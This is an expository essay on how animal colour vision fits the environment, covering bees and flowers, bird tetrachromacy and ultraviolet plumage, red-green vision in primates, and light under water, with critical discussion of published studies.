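Rocks are useful evidence because they can't have evolved to suit an animal's vision. If an animal's vision fits them closely, either the eye adapted or the fit is a coincidence. Chittka and Menzel describe an earlier study that used leaves and forest litter in a similar way. The best pair of receptor types for telling these apart resembled the pairs found in grey squirrels, tree shrews and some frogs.

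Bees' colour discrimination matches the colours of rocks less closely than those of insect-pollinated flowers. Bees discriminate best near 390 and 490 nanometres. The main peaks for the backgrounds are about 40 nanometres above each of these wavelengths, while the peaks for the flowers are 14 and 23 nanometres above them. Bees discriminate relatively badly at the background peak of 429 nanometres, and only 11% of the background steps are below 500 nanometres. These numbers are better evidence that flowers adapted to bees than that insect vision adapted to rocks.

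The simulation shows that an insect with a bee's receptors would have found plenty of colour differences in a world without flowers, but it can't show that the receptors evolved because of them. Dorin and colleagues did not test whether other receptors would have worked less well against the same backgrounds, as Chittka and Menzel did with flowers. They also had to use modern leaves, many presumably from flowering plants, and they chose equal shares of rock, leaf and dead matter for each pool rather than estimating the mix in any ancient landscape.

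Dorin and colleagues also chose to use different thresholds, setting 5% for the backgrounds because it gave about as many steps per sample as 20% did for the flowers. When they applied the 20% threshold to both, flowers were about ten times as likely as background samples to have a step. This is what you would expect if selection had made flowers stand out.

The contrast between the two groups of flowers is probably the most informative result, because both groups grow on the same continent but have different pollinators. Bees can make little use of the peak at 606 nanometres in bird-pollinated flowers, but birds have a receptor for red light.

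### Red flowers and the bee-avoidance hypothesis

Bird-pollinated flowers may have evolved to attract birds, to put off bees, or both. The bee-avoidance hypothesis is that the flowers evolved to put off bees, which often rob them of nectar or pollen.

*Evolution of UV reflection in bee- and bird-pollinated flowers* (Oliveira, Brito and colleagues, 2025) tested this hypothesis on 245 plant species, 136 pollinated by bees and 109 by birds. If the hypothesis is right, red and yellow flowers pollinated by birds should reflect less ultraviolet than those pollinated by bees. White flowers pollinated by birds should reflect more, because a white petal that also reflects ultraviolet excites all three of a bee's receptor types and looks nearly colourless to the bee.

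Related plants can share a colour simply because they inherited it, so Oliveira and colleagues placed the species on an evolutionary tree and fitted models of how ultraviolet reflection changes over time. In the models that fitted best, it follows this rule:

*dX = α(θ − X)dt + σdW*

*X* is the share of a flower's reflected light that is ultraviolet, *dW* is random change, and *σ* scales that change. The other term pulls *X* towards an optimum *θ* with strength *α*. If pollinators shape ultraviolet reflection, flowers with different pollinators should have different optima.

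For red flowers, the optimum was 0.038 higher in species pollinated by bees, as predicted. This is a fairly large difference, since the average ultraviolet share across all species was 0.09. But the sample contained few red flowers pollinated by bees. The reported P-value of less than 0.001 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the test's data are estimates from hundreds of simulated histories of the same plants. Running more simulations could lower the P-value even if no more flowers were sampled.

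In yellow flowers, the result went the other way. Species pollinated by birds had a slightly higher optimum, but the difference (0.0041, P = 0.28) could easily be noise. The method may also have missed a pattern that matters to bees, because many yellow flowers pollinated by bees have a UV bull's eye, which Oliveira and colleagues averaged with the UV-reflecting petal tips. Lunau and colleagues cite an earlier finding that yellow flowers pollinated by hummingbirds in the American tropics absorb ultraviolet all over, which would fit the hypothesis. White flowers showed a small difference in the wrong direction, although the highest optima belonged to white flowers pollinated by birds.

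The hypothesis therefore has some support in red flowers but little elsewhere. Even in red flowers, it is hard to distinguish from the explanation that the colour attracts birds, because the red flowers that bees find dull stand out strongly to birds.

Whitney and colleagues measured flowers from 38 species in Colorado and used models of bee and bird vision to estimate which pairs of flowers from the same species and population each animal could tell apart. On average, bees could distinguish 8.6% of the pairs and birds 56.2%. The limits of bee vision may explain the low figure for bees better than selection by bees against colour variation they could see, because in the models bees could distinguish just as little variation in species that birds pollinate.

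### What the fit says about local tuning

The main evidence that flowers adapted to bees is the age of bees' colour receptors and the differences between flowers with different pollinators. Further evidence is that flower colours are easier for bees to tell apart than for primates, which don't pollinate them, as Hempel de Ibarra, Holtze and colleagues (2022) note in *The role of colour patterns for the recognition of flowers by bees*. Bees may also have adapted slightly to flowers, but the evidence can be explained without this.

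If this is right, an animal's similarity space can suit its tasks very well without having evolved for them. Quine credited natural selection with fitting our sense of similarity to the regularities of nature, but with flowers, selection also changed the regularities. A bee that has found nectar in one kind of flower tends to keep visiting that kind, and a plant loses pollen when the bee strays to another species, so plants often benefit when bees can easily tell their flowers from those of other species. The colour groups that a bee learns are real in the sense that they help it predict where the nectar is, but they exist partly because flowers evolved in response to what bees could see.

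Bees and wasps probably have similar receptors because they inherited them from a common ancestor, not because each species evolved them separately in response to the same world, so the bee's receptors are not good evidence for shared structure either. A better test of local tuning would compare related species that have different receptors and look at things that could not have adapted to being seen, such as water or dead leaves.

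## Birds and ultraviolet colour

Birds have four types of colour receptor, one more than bees and most humans, that together cover the spectrum from ultraviolet to red. Experiments show that birds can tell apart many colours that four receptor types should separate. Researchers know much less about which colours look alike to birds, or how much ultraviolet matters when birds choose a mate. Bird species differ in one of the four receptor types, so comparing them could test local tuning.

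### Four cones and their oil droplets

The four types are all single cones, often called ultraviolet (or violet), blue, green and red. The pigment in the first type absorbs best at 355–426 nanometres, depending on the species, and the pigments in the others absorb best at 427–458, 497–509 and 560–570 nanometres respectively (Olsson, Lind and colleagues, 2021, *Lens and cornea limit UV vision of birds*). Birds also have double cones, which are pairs of cells pressed together. These make up roughly 40–50% of a bird's cones but seem to serve brightness and motion vision (Zueva, Tsytsarev and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond SWS1 Cones*), so they don't count as a fifth receptor type for colour.

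Light usually passes through a tiny drop of oil in the cone before it reaches the pigment. The cone's sensitivity *S* at each wavelength is therefore a product of three things:

*S(λ) = T(λ) D(λ) A(λ)*

*T* is the share of light that gets through the front of the eye, *D* is the share that gets through the droplet, and *A* is how well the pigment absorbs it. Yellow, orange and red droplets block short wavelengths. If a droplet lets through a tenth of the light at 520 nanometres, and the pigment absorbs that light half as well as light at its peak, the cone's sensitivity at 520 nanometres drops from 50% of the pigment's maximum to 5%.

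The droplets block the shorter wavelengths in a cone's range, which narrows the range and shifts its peak towards longer wavelengths. Neighbouring ranges then overlap less, so the cones differ more in their responses to the same light. In the black grouse, the green and red cones should peak at about 532 and 595 nanometres once the droplets are taken into account, according to *Exploring the visual system of the black grouse (Lyrurus tetrix)* (2026). The ultraviolet cone has a transparent droplet, so its short-wavelength limit depends on the rest of the eye.

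### Violet-sensitive and ultraviolet-sensitive birds

The pigment in the ultraviolet cone comes in two versions. *Ultraviolet vision in birds* (Lind, Mitkus and colleagues, 2014) puts peak absorption at 402–426 nanometres in violet-sensitive species, such as chickens and pigeons, and at about 360–373 in ultraviolet-sensitive ones, which include parrots and many songbirds. A single mutation can turn the violet version into the ultraviolet one, and this has happened several times in separate lineages. Violet-sensitive birds still see some ultraviolet, because a pigment also absorbs light on either side of its peak.

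An animal can see ultraviolet only if the light reaches a pigment that responds to it. One of the human pigments does respond to ultraviolet, but the human lens lets through less than 5% of the light below 400 nanometres. Lind and colleagues shone light through the eyes of dead birds and compared 38 species by the wavelength at which half the light got through. This wavelength averaged 323 nanometres in ultraviolet-sensitive species and 358 in violet-sensitive ones.

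Eye size may explain much of why the lens and pigment appear to have evolved to suit each other. Large eyes let through less ultraviolet, and ultraviolet-sensitive birds tend to have small eyes. When Olsson and colleagues allowed for eye size and ancestry in a larger sample, the difference between the two groups shrank to about 10 nanometres and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.10).

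Lind and colleagues also used the receptor noise-limited model to ask whether the pigment or the clear eye matters more. They imagined a feather with a narrow reflectance peak in the ultraviolet and calculated whether a bird could notice the peak getting weaker.

| Pigment | Transparency of the eye | Shortest wavelength at which the bird could notice a change |
|---|---|---|
| Violet | Typical of violet-sensitive birds | 361 nm |
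| Violet | Typical of ultraviolet-sensitive birds | 356 nm |
| Ultraviolet | Typical of violet-sensitive birds | 327 nm |
| Ultraviolet | Typical of ultraviolet-sensitive birds | 320 nm (the shortest tested) |

Differences in ultraviolet vision between birds come mostly from whether they have the violet or the ultraviolet version of a pigment. Two feathers that differ only in a narrow peak at 340 nanometres should look the same to a chicken, which has the violet version, but different to a budgerigar, which has the ultraviolet version. The violet version has a small advantage near 420 nanometres, so neither is better for every colour.

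### A tetrahedron of colours

To map colours for a tetrachromat, an animal with four types of cone, researchers divide each type's response by the total for all four. The resulting shares add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth and the map needs only three dimensions. The map is a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners. A colour that excited only one type of cone would sit at a corner, and grey is at the centre, where every share is a quarter. The same method gives a triangle for a trichromat.

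In the tetrahedron, distance from the centre represents a colour's saturation, and direction represents its hue. Human hues fit on a circle, so one angle specifies a hue. A bird's hues need two angles, as the version of the map in *Hummingbird plumage color diversity exceeds the known gamut of all other birds* (Venable, Gahm and Prum, 2022) shows. The tetrahedron leaves out brightness, which would be a fourth dimension.

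If the edges of the tetrahedron have length 1, the distance between two colours is:

*d = √{[(Δp₁)² + (Δp₂)² + (Δp₃)² + (Δp₄)²] / 2}*

Each *Δp* is the difference between the two colours in one cone's share.

Light of a single wavelength mostly excites one type of cone, or two types whose ranges are next to each other in the spectrum. *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors* (Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues, 2020) defines a nonspectral colour as one that mainly excites cones whose ranges are not next to each other. Humans see one family of such colours, purple, which excites the blue and red cones but not the green cones much. No single wavelength can do this, so there is no purple in a rainbow.

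An animal with *n* receptor types has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 receptor pairs, of which *n* − 1 are neighbours in the spectrum. That leaves one nonspectral pair for a trichromat and three for a tetrachromat. In birds, these three are ultraviolet+green, ultraviolet+red and purple (blue and red). Birds should also have two nonspectral colour families that involve three cone types: ultraviolet+yellow (ultraviolet, green and red) and ultraviolet+purple (ultraviolet, blue and red).

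### Tests on wild hummingbirds

A colour map based on birds' cones doesn't show that birds can distinguish all the colours on it. Stoddard and colleagues tested this on wild broad-tailed hummingbirds in Colorado over three summers. They set up two tubes about a metre apart, each of which blended light from ultraviolet, blue, green and red LEDs into one even colour. One colour marked a saucer of sugar water and the other marked plain water. An observer recorded which one each bird visited first. After every trial, which lasted 25 visits or 15 minutes, the researchers swapped the two positions, so remembering the place didn't help the birds find the sugar water.

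The researchers ran 19 experiments and recorded more than 6,000 visits. Most of the birds were unmarked and new ones kept arriving, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how often experienced birds went first to the colour that signalled sugar. The estimate was 79% for red against green, which should be easy to tell apart. For pairs that included nonspectral colours, it averaged 83% and was above 71% for every pair.

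When both tubes showed the same colour, the estimate was 58%. The model didn't allow for birds doing worse than chance, which pushes estimates above 50%, so this result probably doesn't mean that the birds could smell the sugar or were following each other.

The hummingbirds could tell ultraviolet+red from pure ultraviolet and from pure red. They also distinguished ultraviolet+green and purple from their components, and ultraviolet+yellow from yellow. They could tell apart different mixtures of the same two components, such as 75% ultraviolet with 22% red and 23% ultraviolet with 71% red, which are about 0.5 apart by the formula above. The smallest difference tested was between pure red and a red with 13% ultraviolet, about an eighth of the way along an edge.

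Brightness is unlikely to explain the results. In 16 of the 19 experiments, the two colours should have excited the double cones almost equally. The other three involved ultraviolet light that double cones barely respond to, so the researchers matched the response of the ultraviolet cone instead.

A bird might also succeed by using only one type of cone. Two of the ultraviolet+green mixtures make this less likely, because they should have excited the green cones about equally. They differed in how much they excited the ultraviolet cones, but earlier work suggests that these hummingbirds don't tell pure ultraviolet lights apart by intensity, so the birds were probably comparing signals from both types of cone.

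This is good evidence for fine discrimination in four dimensions, counting brightness, though not quite proof. A direct test would check whether a bird needs a mixture of four lights, and no more, to match any colour. Researchers have done this with goldfish but rarely with birds. It is also unclear whether all hummingbirds have the gene for the ultraviolet cone's pigment. One analysis failed to find it in Anna's hummingbird, although other researchers have sequenced it in three other hummingbird species. If some hummingbirds do lack the gene, they must detect ultraviolet in another way.

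Stoddard and colleagues then estimated that about 30% of 965 plumage colours and 35% of 2,350 plant colours are nonspectral to a hummingbird, compared with 7% and 19% for a human. Some of this gap arises because half of a bird's pairs of cone types are nonadjacent, compared with a third of a human's. The count also classifies each colour by the cones that respond most, even if they respond only slightly more than the others. A near-grey with shares of the total cone response of 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.24 would count as ultraviolet+green, so a stricter rule would give lower figures.

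### Which colours look alike to a bird

Like ΔS, distance in the tetrahedron may not measure how different two colours look. If it did, you might expect hummingbirds to be better at telling two colours apart when the distance between them is larger. Stoddard and colleagues found this trend for colours near the ultraviolet+green edge, but no clear trend for ultraviolet+red. Nobody knows whether ultraviolet+green looks to a bird like a blend of two colours or like a completely new one.

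A generalization test could at least show whether a bird trained on ultraviolet+red then prefers pure red or pure ultraviolet. The hummingbird experiments didn't include one, so claims about how birds group very different colours are mostly inferred from their cones.

Results from one species may not carry over to another either. Lingstädt, Apostel and Rose (2025) point out in *Distribution of dominant wavelengths predicts jackdaw (Corvus monedula) color discrimination performance* that researchers have measured colour discrimination in only a few bird species. They tested two jackdaws, which judged whether pairs of colours on a screen were the same or different. The birds did worst with similar greens, blues and purples. But many of the greens and blues were also closer together in wavelength than the researchers had intended, so the result reflects the colours the screen produced as much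 as the jackdaws' vision.

### Ultraviolet plumage and mates

The best-known case of ultraviolet plumage is the blue tit, a small European songbird. Biologists used to class male and female blue tits as the same colour. In *Blue tits are ultraviolet tits*, Hunt, Bennett and colleagues (1998) measured the feathers and found that the sexes differ in colour on the crest and elsewhere. The blue crest reflects most strongly at about 352 nanometres, in the ultraviolet. Males and females of other species that look alike to humans could differ in the same way, so human vision is a poor basis for judging whether a species' sexes match in colour.

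In laboratory trials, female blue tits preferred males with the brightest crests. These males might have been attractive for some other reason, so Hunt, Cuthill and colleagues (1999), in *Preferences for ultraviolet partners in the blue tit*, offered birds a choice between a partner with normal plumage and one whose ultraviolet reflection the researchers had removed. Males preferred females that still reflected ultraviolet. Females showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

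Later work makes the effect on mating look smaller and less certain. Parker (2013), in *What do we really know about the signalling role of plumage colour*, reviewed 52 studies of blue tits that had estimated more than 1,200 statistical relationships with plumage colour. Of the roughly 1,000 results that could have been used in a combined analysis, more than 400 were reported without details of their strength and direction. There were also signs that the published results were a biased sample. Parker's only highly robust conclusion was that males reflect more ultraviolet and yellow than females.

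If both sexes prefer strong ultraviolet, birds with similar crests should pair up. *Female attractiveness affects paternal investment* (2012) reports a correlation of 0.73 between partners' ultraviolet colour, but from only 19 pairs. *Assortative mating by colored ornaments in blue tits* (Fargevieille, Grégoire and colleagues, 2017) covers 1,657 pairs in four French populations over ten years. Correlations for the blue crown and yellow breast ranged from about −0.4 to 0.6 in individual years, but the overall correlation was 0.2 or less in every population. At 0.2, one partner's colour accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other's. Mate choice might not explain all of this correlation, because partners that share a habitat may grow similar feathers.

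### Is ultraviolet special?

A preference for ultraviolet doesn't show that ultraviolet works differently from other colours. Hausmann, Arnold and colleagues (2003) argued in *Ultraviolet signals in birds are special* that it has a special role. Savard (2011) lists the usual reasons for thinking so: ultraviolet suits signals at short range, stands out against most backgrounds and is invisible to some predators.

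The last reason is weaker than it sounds. Stevens and Cuthill, in *Hidden Messages* (2007), note that songbirds' main predators are often birds of prey, which can see ultraviolet, and they conclude that the evidence generally doesn't favour a special channel. I would not dismiss

 the idea completely, though, because birds of prey probably see ultraviolet less well than blue tits do. In the measurements of Lind and colleagues, half the light gets into a blue tit's eye at 316 nanometres, but a sparrowhawk's eye doesn't let half through until 369, and the sparrowhawk has the violet pigment. A blue tit's crest should therefore look duller in the ultraviolet to a sparrowhawk than to another blue tit, though not invisible.

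Ultraviolet is rarely a separate signal in plumage. *Deep learning image segmentation reveals patterns of UV reflectance evolution* (2022) found ultraviolet reflectance across the passerines, the order that includes songbirds, particularly as a component of other colours. It was more prominent in forest species and in regions with a lot of ultraviolet sunlight, which suggests that plumage adapts to the available light. Related species also tended to have similar ultraviolet reflectance.

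### An old fourth cone

Birds inherited their fourth cone, and the dimension of colour it adds, from early vertebrates rather than evolving it to see plumage. Early vertebrates already had four cone pigments, and Stoddard and colleagues note that every major branch of vertebrates except mammals still has this arrangement.

Plumage uses less than half of the colours this makes possible. Venable and colleagues found that hummingbird feathers fill 34.2% of the tetrahedron, and that adding an earlier sample of other birds raises the figure only to 40.5%. They think many of the gaps are colours that feathers can't easily produce, rather than colours that would make poor signals.

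The switch from the violet pigment to the ultraviolet one is a better candidate for local tuning, because it is more recent and has happened repeatedly. But plumage doesn't reliably predict which pigment a bird has. Male great bowerbirds court females with feathers and objects that reflect ultraviolet, yet *Functional characterization of spectral tuning mechanisms in the great bowerbird* shows that the species has the violet version.

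## Red-green vision in primates

Placental mammals kept only two of the four cone pigments that early vertebrates had, probably because their ancestors were active at night. Primates are the only placental mammals that have regained a third, which lets them tell red from green. In most monkeys of Central and South America, some members of a troop can do this and others can't. This lets biologists compare animals of the same species, living in the same forest, that have different colour spaces, which they could not do with bees or birds.

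### How primates regained a third cone

The typical mammal has one cone type for short wavelengths and one for longer wavelengths. The gene for the longer-wavelength pigment is on the X chromosome. Kawamura (2016), in *Color vision diversity and significance in primates inferred from genetic and field studies*, describes three ways primates came to have two versions of this pigment.

In the ancestors of Old World monkeys and apes (including humans), a pigment gene on the X chromosome duplicated, and the two copies came to differ. Because the copies sit side by side on the same chromosome, both sexes are trichromats. Their pigments peak near 530 and 560 nanometres, and they also have a short-wavelength pigment. Most American monkeys have only one copy of the gene on each X chromosome, but different individuals carry different variants of it. Howler monkeys, which are also American, had a separate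 duplication and are all trichromats.

Small changes in the pigment shift the wavelength it absorbs most. Most of the variation among primates comes from three positions in the protein, where changes lower this peak from 560 nanometres by about 5, 10 and 17 nanometres. All three together should lower it to 528, but the changes interact slightly, and the actual peak in capuchin monkeys is about 532.

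The new pigment also had to be in separate cones from the old one, and the nervous system had to be able to compare their signals. In Old World primates, a stretch of DNA near the two pigment genes switches on just one of them in each cone. Primates already had retinal nerve cells that compared one or a few cones with the cones around them, which makes primate vision sharp. Once neighbouring cones had different pigments, the same nerve cells could respond to the difference between red and green. Kawamura suggests that other mammals never gained trichromacy partly because they lack this wiring.

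Red-green vision may not have required much new brain anatomy either. *Neuronal number and somal volume in calbindin-expressing neurons* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of 10 trichromat and 14 dichromat marmosets, which found no significant difference in the size of the brain region that relays signals from the eye or in its number of relay cells.

### Dichromats and trichromats in one troop

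In monkey species whose X chromosome carries one copy of the long-wavelength pigment gene, a male has only one X, so he has one long-wavelength pigment and is a dichromat. A female has two X chromosomes, but each of her cones uses only one of them, at random. If her two X chromosomes carry different variants of the gene, she has two kinds of long-wavelength cone and is a trichromat. Otherwise she is a dichromat like the males.

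White-faced capuchins have three variants of the red-green opsin gene, which produce three kinds of dichromat and three kinds of trichromat. In *Droplet Digital PCR Provides Highly Sensitive and Accurate Opsin Gene SNP Detection*, Fernandes, Cheves Hernández and colleagues (2025) used DNA from faeces to identify which variants 211 wild capuchins in Costa Rica carried.

| Peaks of the long-wavelength pigments | Colour vision | Females | Males |
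|---|---|---|---|
| 560 nm | Dichromat | 33 | 68 |
| 545 nm | Dichromat | 4 | 18 |
| 532 nm | Dichromat | 1 | 26 |
| 532 and 560 nm | Trichromat | 35 | 0 |
| 532 and 545 nm | Trichromat | 14 | 0 |
| 545 and 560 nm | Trichromat | 12 | 0 |

Only 29% of the monkeys were trichromats, although 62% of the females were. If a female's two variants are independent of each other, the expected share of trichromats among females is:

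*1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)*

Each *p* is the frequency of one variant. The frequencies in these females were 57%, 26% and 17%, which gives a predicted share of 58%, close to the observed share. Equal frequencies would give 67%, the highest possible.

Kawamura argues that if selection simply favoured trichromats, it would therefore make the variants equally common. The 560-nanometre variant may be the most common because it also helps dichromats. Its peak is furthest from that of the short-wavelength cone, so dichromats with this variant can separate blues from yellows best. The 532-nanometre variant is worse for dichromats but useful to trichromats, because its peak is furthest from 560 nanometres. A mother passes her variants to her sons as well as her daughters, so selection may have to balance the effects on both.

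### Fruit and young leaves

The oldest explanation for red-green vision is that it helps primates find fruit. If so, a trichromat's cones should separate fruit from leaves much better than a dichromat's, and trichromats should do better at feeding on fruit. Another explanation is that it helps primates find young leaves, which are often reddish in the tropics and are an important food when fruit is scarce. In that case, edible leaves should differ from other leaves mainly in how red they are, and the primates that eat the most leaves should benefit most from trichromacy.

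Daniel Osorio and Misha Vorobyev tested the fruit hypothesis in 1996 by asking which cones would distinguish the most fruits from leaves. They assumed pigments peaking at 430 and 565 nanometres and found that a third would work best between 490 and 530. The actual third pigment is at the edge of this range. But Regan and colleagues (1998) point out that Osorio and Vorobyev measured cultivated fruit from supermarkets, which people may have bred to look attractive.

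Sumner and Mollon (2000), in *Chromaticity as a signal of ripeness in fruits taken by primates*, studied wild fruit in Kibale Forest in Uganda. In companion work, they took 1,540 spectra of the fruits and young leaves that six primate species eat, and 530 of mature leaves from the same plants. They described each colour by *L*/(*L* + *M*), where *L* and *M* are the amounts of light caught by the red and green cones. They then calculated how well each food stood out:

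*signal-to-noise ratio = |T − B| / √(V₁ + V₂)*

*T* is the food's value of *L*/(*L* + *M*), and *B* is the average for mature leaves. *V₁* is the variance among the leaves, and *V₂* the variance from random fluctuations in how many photons the cones catch. A food therefore stands out if it differs from the average leaf by much more than leaves differ from one another.

Sumner and Mollon repeated this for 6,670 pairs of hypothetical pigments. For the fruit that blue monkeys eat, the best pair peaked at 524 and 564 nanometres, and the monkeys' own pigments, at about 531 and 561, scored 98% as high. A dichromat with a pigment near 430 nanometres could not score above 20%, whatever its other pigment was.

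Mature leaves vary very little in *L*/(*L* + *M*), although their brightness can vary a thousandfold between sun and shade. They therefore form a narrow band in a trichromat's colour space, and most other things fall outside it. The peak sensitivities of the *L* and *M* pigments are only about 30 nanometres apart, compared with roughly 100 for bees' pigments. This closer spacing allows finer distinctions among reds and greens but reduces some discrimination of other hues.

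The monkeys' and chimpanzees' pigments scored 96–98% of the maximum for fruit and 83–93% for young leaves. The scores for leaves were lower mainly because young leaves look more like mature leaves than fruit does. These results are good evidence that the pigments suit life among leaves, but they do not show which food mattered, because the best pigments were similar for both.

Dominy and Lucas (2001), in *Ecological importance of trichromatic vision to primates*, compared fruits and leaves by recording what four primate species in the same forest ate. The leaves the primates ate differed in colour from mature leaves only along the red-green axis, and redder leaves tended to have more protein and be less tough. The fruits they ate also differed from leaves in brightness and along the yellow-blue axis, so a dichromat could have used those differences to find them. Dominy and Lucas concluded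 that leaf-eating had a unique role in maintaining trichromacy in Old World primates.

The four species have very different digestive systems but did not differ significantly in the leaf colours they chose. This could count as shared structure, because redder leaves tend to be more tender and have more protein, whichever primate eats them. But all four species are trichromats, so the study couldn't show that dichromats do worse. Redness is also not always the cue, since one of the forest's colobus monkeys feeds mostly on the pale green young leaves of one tree species.

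Howler monkeys eat more leaves than other American monkeys. In *Howler monkey foraging ecology suggests convergent evolution of routine trichromacy*, Melin, Khetpal and colleagues (2017) found that many of the howlers' important food plants have reddish young leaves, which should stand out more to trichromats. All the howlers they examined had genes for two distinct long-wavelength pigments.

*Alouatta Trichromatic Color Vision* suggests that howlers and Old World primates may have similar pigments because these pigments work best for telling red from green. But the same two variants, most sensitive at about 530 and 560 nanometres, are found in other American monkeys too, so howlers may have combined variants that their ancestors already had.

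Selection for red-green vision in howlers also seems less strict than the leaf hypothesis might suggest. Melin, Khetpal and colleagues found hybrid pigment genes on 13% of howler X chromosomes. A male with a hybrid gene distinguishes reds from greens less well because his two pigments have more similar sensitivities. Models similar to ΔS predict that he still does much better than a dichromat. Such variants are very rare in Old World monkeys. Kawamura reports that only 3 of 744 male long-tailed macaques were dichromats, although these monkeys mostly eat fruit.

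Comparisons between regions are also inconclusive. *Palm fruit colours are linked to the broad-scale distribution and diversification of primate colour vision systems* covers more than 400 primate species and 1,700 palms. In Africa, there are more trichromatic primate species where a larger share of palms have conspicuous fruit, as the fruit hypothesis predicts. The pattern does not hold in Asia or the Americas.

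### Feeding rates in the wild

Captive trichromats are better than dichromats at finding reddish food, but for years researchers struggled to show the same in the wild. Kawamura reviews studies of capuchins and tamarins that found no difference in energy intake or ability to find feeding sites. Hiramatsu, Melin and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Achromatic Contrast in Short-Range Fruit Foraging of Primates*, found that dichromat spider monkeys were just as good as trichromats at finding fruit at close range. How easily the monkeys found a fruit depended mostly on how much its brightness differed from that of the leaves, a difference both types can see.

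Melin, Chiou and colleagues (2017), in *Trichromacy increases fruit intake rates of wild capuchins*, ran a much larger test. They watched 72 capuchins of known colour vision type for 14 months and recorded 19,043 feeding events on the fruit of 27 plant species. They controlled for plant species and age, because some fruits are harder to handle than others and young monkeys eat at a different rate from adults. Trichromats ate faster than dichromats from plants with conspicuously coloured fruit.

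Every male is a dichromat, so a difference between the sexes could be mistaken for an effect of colour vision. That is unlikely here because sex had no significant effect on how fast the monkeys ate. This study is probably the best evidence for the fruit hypothesis in wild animals. The earlier studies may have missed the effect because they were smaller or combined conspicuous fruits with dull ones.

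Trichromats' advantage in finding food could be larger at a distance, where smell and touch help less. In a simulation that Kawamura describes, trichromat capuchins could distinguish about 70–80% of their fruits from leaves, and dichromats less than a third. A long-distance advantage is hard to test directly because observers can't tell when a monkey first notices a distant tree. Hogan, Fedigan and colleagues (2018), in *Trichromatic perception of flower colour improves resource detection among New World monkeys*, found that trichromat capuchins fed in small patches of flowers significantly more often than dichromats. Small patches are easy to overlook, so the result is consistent with trichromats being better at finding food.

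Dichromats can use other senses to make up for some of the colour differences they can't see. *Anatomy and dietary specialization influence sensory behaviour among sympatric primates*, a study of capuchins, spider monkeys and howlers, reports that dichromats sniff and bite fruit more often than trichromats do. Two fruits that look the same colour to a dichromat may still smell different, so colour vision alone doesn't determine which fruits the animal treats as alike.

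### Camouflaged insects

Dichromats seem to be better at finding some foods. Capuchins also eat insects, many of which are camouflaged. According to Discover's *The Upside of Color Blindness*, dichromats tried to catch nearly 20 surface-dwelling insects an hour and trichromats about 16. These figures count attempts rather than catches, but dichromats also do better in experiments with camouflaged targets. This may be because patches of red and green distract trichromats from differences in texture or outline.

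If this is right, an extra dimension of colour has a drawback even though the receptors lose no information. A trichromat could in principle ignore the difference between red and green, but its visual system may not be able to do so while searching. According to a summary of the howler study on TheScienceBreaker, a site where researchers explain their papers, howlers rarely hunt camouflaged prey. They would therefore gain less from having dichromats in the troop.

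DePasquale, Hogan and colleagues (2023), in *Does colour vision type drive dietary and nutritional niche differentiation*, compared the diets of dichromatic and trichromatic capuchins, studying only adult females so that sex differences would not be mistaken for effects of colour vision. Dichromats ate more camouflaged insects that live on surfaces, while trichromats ate more ants that they had to extract. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, dichromats also ate more dark reddish figs, which were probably easy for both types to see because they were darker than the leaves. Overall, the two types got similar nutrition.

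### Why both types persist

Genetic evidence reviewed by Kawamura shows that selection has kept several pigment variants in capuchins and spider monkeys. An advantage for trichromats could explain this. When a variant is rare, a female that carries it almost always has a different variant on her other X chromosome, so she is a trichromat. Her advantage would help the variant spread until more females inherited two copies of it.

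However, 26 years of records from wild capuchins showed no difference between trichromat and dichromat females in fertility, survival or the survival of their offspring. This is evidence against a large advantage for trichromats, but there could still be a small one. Capuchins breed slowly, so a 1% difference in surviving offspring could go undetected in one population's records and still matter over thousands of generations.

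Trichromats and dichromats may also help each other. *Group benefit associated with polymorphic trichromacy in a Malagasy primate (Propithecus verreauxi)* reports that sifakas, a kind of lemur, were in better condition in groups that included a trichromat, even if they were dichromats themselves. If a trichromat leads its whole group to fruit, comparing members of the same group will underestimate how useful trichromacy is. Dichromats could also have an advantage while they are rare, because they would have less competition for camouflaged insects.

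### Reading skin colour

Red-green vision may also help primates notice changes in each other's skin colour. The faces of female macaques change colour around the time they are ready to mate. In *Experimental evidence that primate trichromacy is well suited for detecting primate social colour signals*, researchers altered photographs of these faces to simulate vision with different sets of cones. They then showed people pairs of photographs of the same female and asked which showed her when she was ready to mate. People did better with the cones of Old World primates than with cones that had evenly spaced sensitivities or with any dichromat's cones.

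This suggests that the narrow gap between the red and green cones is useful for more than finding food. But as with bees and flowers, a good fit between vision and colour doesn't show which one adapted to the other. Red-green vision might have evolved for finding food, and red skin might then have become a useful signal because other primates could already see it. Skin colour also can't easily explain why trichromat capuchins eat conspicuous fruit faster, although both uses could have helped to maintain the same cones.

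### What a mixed troop can test

Monkey species in which colour vision varies between individuals provide something close to a natural experiment. A mother with two gene variants passes one or the other to each daughter by chance, so sisters with the same parents can differ in colour vision while sharing much of their upbringing. If they feed differently, ancestry and habitat are much less likely to be the reason than in a comparison between a bee and a bird. Direct experiments on the benefits of colour vision are still very rare in any animal, as *Color vision improves foraging success and accelerates reproduction in a jumping spider* (2026) points out.

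The capuchin results support a modest version of local tuning, in which a finer colour space helps with some tasks and hinders others. They are weaker evidence about why trichromacy first evolved. Capuchins in Costa Rica today may use red-green vision differently from the Old World monkeys in which the gene first duplicated, and selection may keep a trait for reasons unrelated to its origin.

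## Fish and mantis shrimps: colour vision under water

Water absorbs and scatters some wavelengths more than others, so two animals a few metres apart can live in light of different colours. In the deep sea, the daylight that remains is a narrow blue band between 470 and 480 nanometres, according to *Rhodopsin in the Dark Hot Sea*. The light in lakes varies more. *Visual Sensitivity of Deepwater Fishes in Lake Superior* reports that light of 500 nanometres reaches deepest in spring and summer, and light of 550 nanometres does in autumn, when the water contains more particles. In the murky water of Lake Victoria, the light gets redder with depth.

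These differences help test whether receptors are tuned to local light. If a fish's receptors match the light where it lives, the receptors probably adapted to the light, since water can't evolve to suit the eyes of fish the way flowers could evolve to suit the eyes of bees. For example, three deepwater species in Lake Superior are most sensitive at 525 nanometres, halfway between the two seasonal values, although three species in one lake could match by coincidence.

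### Sensory drive

In 1992 the biologist John Endler described how local light might also affect which mates animals choose, an idea called sensory drive. The light in a habitat shapes its animals' receptors. The receptors shape which signals the animals notice and prefer, and these preferences shape the signals that evolve. Guppies may be an example. According to *A genetically explicit model of speciation by sensory drive*, their vision may have evolved to detect food, and the females' preference for orange males may be a by-product.

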